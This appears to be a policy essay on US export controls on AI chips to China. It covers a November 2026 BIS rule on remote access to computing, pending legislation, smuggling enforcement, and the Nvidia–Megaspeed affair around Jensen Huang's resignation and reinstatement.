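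BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that online shops and social media companies show their users, on the grounds that they don't pose the same threat. The exemption could matter a lot for a company like ByteDance, which runs TikTok and also builds large AI models. The same chip can be used to rank videos or train a language model, and the company renting it out may not be able to tell which the customer is doing.

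The second main change requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". This licence isn't needed if the chips are for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, but exporters who use this exclusion have to file reports, monthly according to Stan. So Microsoft, unlike a Malaysian rival, can equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence. The exclusion does not seem to cover the separate licence for serving Chinese customers, which Microsoft would still need above the threshold.

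BIS also made it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign chip factories. A factory must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre processors unless it has grounds to decide otherwise, and the new rule removes some of those grounds for designers in countries that need a licence. Huawei's orders from TSMC through another company showed that this gap was real, though it is separate from renting computing abroad.

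Finally, the rule repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licence requirement and its controls on AI model weights. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025 it promised a replacement. For the next 18 months no general rule covered remote access, so Chinese companies could rent access to chips they couldn't buy.

### How much 12,000,000 is

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so:

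**12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758**

A data centre can therefore provide up to 757 H100s to Chinese customers without a licence. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so in practice the limit is 94 servers. The 300 servers in the Wall Street Journal's story would be more than three times the limit if they held H100s. The limit allows fewer of the newer chips. An NVL72 rack has a TPP of about 2.9 million, so a data centre can provide up to four racks without a licence.

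The threshold still leaves room for the sort of training run that made DeepSeek famous, but not for one at the frontier. The H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3 do arithmetic as fast as H100s, so 757 H100s could repeat that run in about five months. GPT-5 took about 19 times as much computing, by Epoch AI's rough estimate, and the same chips would need about eight years to do it.

The rule is less clear about how the limit applies to several customers. BIS refers in some places to computing power for "companies" from China and in others to computing power for "an entity". If ten Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s from the same data centre, none comes close to the threshold, but together they exceed it. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold and how BIS adds up computing power as key issues for companies to raise during the comment period, which ends on 19 January 2027.

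### Early effects and doubts

By early December the rule had been in force for barely two weeks, and its main visible result was legal advice. Data centres that were already providing that much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

BIS said that operators of those existing services who miss the deadline will "face future export restrictions". It did not say they would be fined. An operator that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips will take this seriously, but one that is happy with the chips it has may not. BIS may have chosen the softer threat because many of these data centres broke no obvious rule when they bought their chips. Morrison Foerster called BIS's claims about the legality of earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

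The licensing policy may matter even more than the threshold. BIS said it would review applications case by case, which leaves officials free to approve as many as they like, but it would normally refuse a Chinese company that wanted to buy the same chips for its own data centre outside China. If BIS keeps both policies, Chinese companies will still find it easier to rent the chips than to buy them.

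Some of the doubts concern who wrote the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed it. ("Super intelligence" is now the government's official term for AI.) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written, according to Stan. BIS still has to enforce the rule. Johnson (2026) pointed out in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the government had not asked for comments first, as it usually does, so nobody outside had a chance to find the unclear parts before they became law.

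BIS had already faced complaints about enforcement. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren used a statutory power to demand information about what the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) called a failure to enforce the chip controls. In the new rule, BIS threatened consequences for countries that tolerate evasion, including restrictions on their exports to the United States. The threat could persuade Malaysia or Singapore to check more carefully, but it would also damage relations with countries whose help BIS needs.

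### The case for letting China rent

A few days before the rule came out, Patel and colleagues objected to the whole idea of a bill with the same purpose. They support some restrictions, and even think something like the Diffusion Rule would make the most sense, but they see several advantages in Chinese laboratories renting chips outside China. American companies make the profit. The US government can watch what the laboratories do and cut them off almost at once. American start-ups benefit from the research and free models that the laboratories publish, and China has slightly less reason to use its own chips.

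Renting computing abroad keeps Chinese developers on CUDA without giving China the hardware, so the United States keeps some control over how much computing they use. This is a better version of Huang's platform argument than the one he gave in Taipei.

The control is weaker than it sounds, though. If Washington cuts off a laboratory after it has trained a model, the laboratory keeps the model. Monitoring customers also depends on the cloud companies, which have not always been sure what they may report. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes a bill that two members of Congress introduced in June 2026 to let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse. One of the sponsors, Josh Gottheimer, said that companies needed "legal clarity" to do so, which suggests that the monitoring was not already working well.

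### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress had been trying to regulate rented computing before BIS acted. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 export control law to let BIS regulate remote access as it regulates exports. The bill would cover a foreign person who uses a controlled item over a network from another location, if the commerce secretary decides the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

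The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. A matching Senate bill from David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, had gone to the same committee in December 2025, according to wtfvote.us' *Remote Access Security Act*. Neither had become law by mid-November 2026, when Patel and colleagues thought this bill or a similar one was now likely to move forward.

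The act would not ban anything by itself, but it would let BIS write rules that regulate rented computing directly. Under the November rule, BIS has to do this indirectly, by basing its restriction on the movement or changed use of a chip abroad. Rules under the act could probably also cover chips inside the United States, which nobody has exported and which the November rule does not appear to reach.

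*Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported that senators were also considering two additions to the annual defence bill. One would require security mechanisms that can show whether a chip has gone to a country of concern, and the other would ban exports of certain very powerful chips to such countries. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reported that by 24 November many Republicans were signalling support for tighter controls, possibly enough to override a veto.

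### Can controls like these work?

During the House debate in January, the Democrat Gabe Amo said that the controls were clearly working because China and Russia had tried so hard to get round them (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). But attempts to evade a rule show only that it gets in people's way, not that it works, because people would try just as hard if they nearly always succeeded.

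Prices are a better guide. If smugglers could bring in as many chips as Chinese companies wanted, competition between them would push the price in China down towards the price elsewhere, plus a modest premium for risk and trouble. Blackwell servers cost several times as much in China as elsewhere. Washington has licensed H200s for China, so China's own import limits may explain much of their high price, but Washington has not licensed Blackwells. So the controls seem to work rather like a very heavy tax, in that Chinese companies can get the chips but get far fewer for their money.

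Unlike smuggling, renting computing power abroad was hardly restricted until November 2026, so it doesn't show that controls can't be enforced. American officials knew about the gap. Amo pointed out that the Diffusion Rule had included steps against remote access, and the Trump administration dropped the rule without replacing it.

The smuggling is harder to excuse. Chips are small and very valuable, which helps smugglers, and no customs service can open every box. But the trade should be easier to police than most, because nearly all the chips come from one company, which knows its first customers, and they are of little use until someone installs them in a building with a large supply of electricity. Yet in 2025 BIS had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia. The government has tried so little enforcement that it is hard to conclude enforcement is impossible.

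Chips that report their location would make diversion easier to catch. But Beijing had already objected to a supposed backdoor in the H20, and an openly installed tracker would give it another reason to refuse even the chips that Washington wants to sell.

The November rule should be a useful test. If it works, Chinese companies that lose their rented chips after 17 February will look for replacements at home, and the price of a smuggled Blackwell server should rise.

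## Huang's interest in the question and the events of November 2026

BIS issued its November rule during a scandal over Huang, and much of that month's debate about export controls concerned whether anyone should still listen to him. Nvidia makes money selling chips to China, which had always been a reason to treat his claims with care.

### What Nvidia stood to gain

Huang guessed in Taipei that the Chinese market would be worth $50 billion a year. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia kept about 56 cents of every dollar of revenue as profit. If it won the whole Chinese market at that margin, it would earn about $28 billion more a year. Huang owns between 3% and 4% of the company, so his share of the extra profit would be about $1 billion.

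That is a ceiling. Nvidia would have to share the market with Huawei, and Washington takes 25% of licensed H200 sales. (This also gives the US government a financial interest in the sales it is supposed to police.)

Nvidia has a longer-term interest too. Huang describes keeping the world's developers on American technology as a national goal, but he mostly means CUDA, which Nvidia owns. A policy can be good for both Nvidia and the United States, but Huang has a strong incentive to believe that their interests coincide even when they don't.

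### How the company made its case

Huang did much of the lobbying himself. The Associated Press reported that he met President Trump and, separately, Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2025. Five days later Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The Associated Press later credited Huang with persuading him, though the timing doesn't prove that the meeting changed Trump's mind. Huang also joined Trump's trip to China in May 2026. Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026) described their ties as close.

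Nvidia opposed the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 proposal in Congress to make chipmakers offer scarce AI chips to American customers before selling them to China. Microsoft and Amazon, which buy huge quantities of Nvidia's chips and would have gained priority over Chinese buyers, reportedly supported it. Congress left it out of that year's defence bill.

Patel and colleagues called Huang the biggest defender of Chinese access to chips and, when he resigned, predicted that restrictions would tighten much faster. They may have overstated his influence, but few other executives could raise the matter with the president in person.

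### The Megaspeed inquiry

Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China, was an Nvidia customer. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department on 17 November, the Department of Justice (2026) said Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected a Megaspeed site with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments did not publish what Megaspeed told the agents, and nobody had announced charges against the company by early December.

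The New York Times had given a more awkward account on 9 November, quoted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). It reported that Nvidia's general counsel had emailed the Commerce agents for information about the inquiry, saying that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the emails to August 2025. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to follow procedure strictly. Some officials thought that Kessler's dealings with Nvidia had broken procedure and might taint the case. The Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work.

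The Times's sources said the case moved to the Justice Department, where prosecutors can bring criminal charges, to protect it from any appearance of influence. Their account doesn't support the reading that Nvidia got an investigation shut down. The joint statement doesn't mention the email, but its order of events is compatible with the Times's account.

The move may still have slowed the case. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), a log of the public record, notes that Singapore asked Washington for help in September 2025 and says it got "limited information or assistance". Trump said Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, "might have delayed it". Neither remark shows that Nvidia caused a delay.

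Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes a 3 December CBS News report that dozens of Commerce investigations into Nvidia chips had nearly stopped in 2025 and that frustrated investigators had begun taking cases to the FBI. One former official said that cases "died inside Commerce". The two departments had already defended their record in the joint statement, citing 17 defendants charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under Trump. Both accounts could be accurate, since six investigations could have led to charges while dozens of others stalled.

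### Huang's relationship with a Megaspeed executive

In early November 2026, Huang acknowledged a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. US officials reportedly believed she worked for Chinese intelligence. Stanciuc reported that China called the spying claims smears.

This matters for chip policy because she had led a company that was buying Nvidia's chips while under investigation for where they went. Any chief executive with such a customer has a conflict of interest, whether or not the customer is a spy.

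On 8 November Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation. Before its investigators had done any work, the board said it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or the company's secrets. Huang apologised to employees the same day in Nvidia's *A Message to Our Company* and promised to cooperate, but did not mention Megaspeed.

Huang gave a fuller reply when Congress questioned him. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he had never given the executive sensitive or confidential information and had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips. He also said he believed Nvidia had never supplied controlled chips to a buyer that it thought was passing them on to China or would do so.

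In that last denial, Huang addresses only what Nvidia believed, but under the EAR, awareness of a high probability of a violation also counts as knowledge. Investigators will also want to know which warning signs Nvidia saw, and when.

By early December the main claims stood like this:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Huang had a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive | Huang admits it |
| She worked for Chinese intelligence | US officials reportedly believe it, and China rejects it |
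| Huang gave her confidential information | Huang denies it, and the board's investigation continues |
| Megaspeed sent Nvidia chips to China | The Justice Department is investigating, with no charges announced |
| Nvidia knowingly sold chips to smugglers | Huang denies it, and the joint statement did not allege it |
| Nvidia's email led Commerce to stop its inquiry | Unnamed officials link the two, and Commerce says it followed the rules |

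### Resignation and return

Huang resigned on 12 November. Nvidia gave no reason in its announcement, which named Colette Kress, the finance chief, as interim chief executive and Harvey Jones as chair of the board. Reuters attributed the resignation to the revelations about his private life and the suspected spy. Patel and colleagues said they believed that smuggling and pressure from American intelligence agencies caused it, but they gave no direct evidence.

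If intelligence agencies did want Huang out, they got what they wanted only briefly. *Nvidia’s Board Reinstates Jensen Huang As CEO In Surprise Move* (Martin, 2026) reports that Jones ruled out his return on 18 November. Five days later the board voted unanimously to reinstate him. Nvidia's shares rose more than 31% before the market opened, so investors thought he was worth a great deal to the company, though part of the rise may have reflected hopes for looser export rules.

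Nvidia said the board was confident that Huang's return posed no national security risk because it had received input from "senior levels of the United States government." The company did not name the officials or publish what they said, and no government agency has published a finding that clears him.

The input also came from an administration whose president wanted Huang back. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reported his testimony that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board. Trump called the reinstatement the "correct and proper decision", according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026). The officials may have had good intelligence reasons for their advice, but outsiders can't tell whether they did.

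The board kept its investigation open, set up a committee on national security and export controls, and began looking for a chief compliance officer. These are sensible steps, but Nvidia took them more than a year after putting Megaspeed on its no-sell list.

### What Congress asked for

On 4 November, before Huang admitted anything, the Republican chairs of three House committees asked him to attend a closed briefing. On the day he resigned, the senior Democrats on two other House committees, Judiciary and Foreign Affairs, opened an investigation into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. They asked Lutnick for records showing whether Nvidia had contacted the Megaspeed investigators and whether anyone had halted their inquiry. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed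 Case* (2026) reported that they set a deadline of 1 December.

On that date House lawmakers questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours. Two days later he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee, exactly a year after his private meeting with its Republican members. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, told the hearing that the main questions were about Nvidia's profits and the government's conduct, not Huang's private life (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

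Huang's answer to Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, was the most useful for judging his earlier claims. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," Huang said. In May 2025 he had told reporters there was no evidence of diversion. By then, Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed for months, and it asked Nvidia for its sales records that month. The public record doesn't show whether the request arrived before Huang spoke, or whether he knew about it.

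Some senators accused Huang of lying about chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, wanted the committee to subpoena Nvidia's directors. The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December. No committee had published findings by 5 December.

### What the affair does to the argument

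Catherine Thorbecke wrote in The Straits Times that Huang's case for selling chips to China had "gone out the window". She had previously attributed his advocacy to ordinary self-interest, because billions of dollars were at stake, but she thought the spying allegations made that explanation less clear. Her point about his standing applied "whether he was wrong or right", so even on her account the affair does not settle whether the controls failed.

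The allegations don't add much to the explanation either. Nvidia would have wanted looser rules no matter whom Huang knew, and he has said roughly what one would expect from the head of a company shut out of a large market.

Mueller thinks the scandal has hidden the policy question. He argues that Washington's chip controls depend on treating AI as a weapon and its development as a race, and he rejects both ideas. He compares the controls to US attempts in the 1990s to restrict cryptography exports, which the government largely gave up after companies and campaigners resisted. The comparison is weak on enforcement, because anyone can copy an encryption program, while only a few factories in the world can make an advanced AI chip. It works better as a reminder that the government can exaggerate the danger of a mostly civilian technology.

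A speaker's interest affects how much his word is worth. Suppose that Huang would call the controls a failure 99% of the time if they had failed, and 95% of the time if they had worked. Someone who started out thinking failure was 50% likely should then move to:

**0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) ≈ 51%**

So his verdict is almost no evidence by itself. But it doesn't count against him, because the probability that he is right hasn't fallen below 50%. To learn more, we have to look at his reasons, most of which can be judged without trusting him. For instance, outside estimates support his 50% figure for market share better than his 95% figure.

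By the same reasoning, Huang's statements against his own interest deserve more weight. Nvidia gains nothing when he admits that smugglers are moving its chips, or that the original controls may have made sense at the time.

A speaker with a stake in the question can also mislead by leaving out relevant facts, even if everything he says is true. Huang left out the benefits of the controls, and checking his figures wouldn't reveal the omission.

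The AI companies that favour controls deserve the same scrutiny. Mueller says that frontier laboratories want protection from competition. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would probably support the controls whether or not they worked well, so Dario Amodei's endorsement is also weak evidence that they work. But Amodei had something to lose by speaking out. Nvidia supplies Anthropic with chips and agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in the company. Two months later, Amodei compared Nvidia's H200 sales to arming North Korea.

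He was right that the gap in chips would grow, but less clearly right about how much that would hold back Chinese models or how hard it would be to hide large-scale smuggling.
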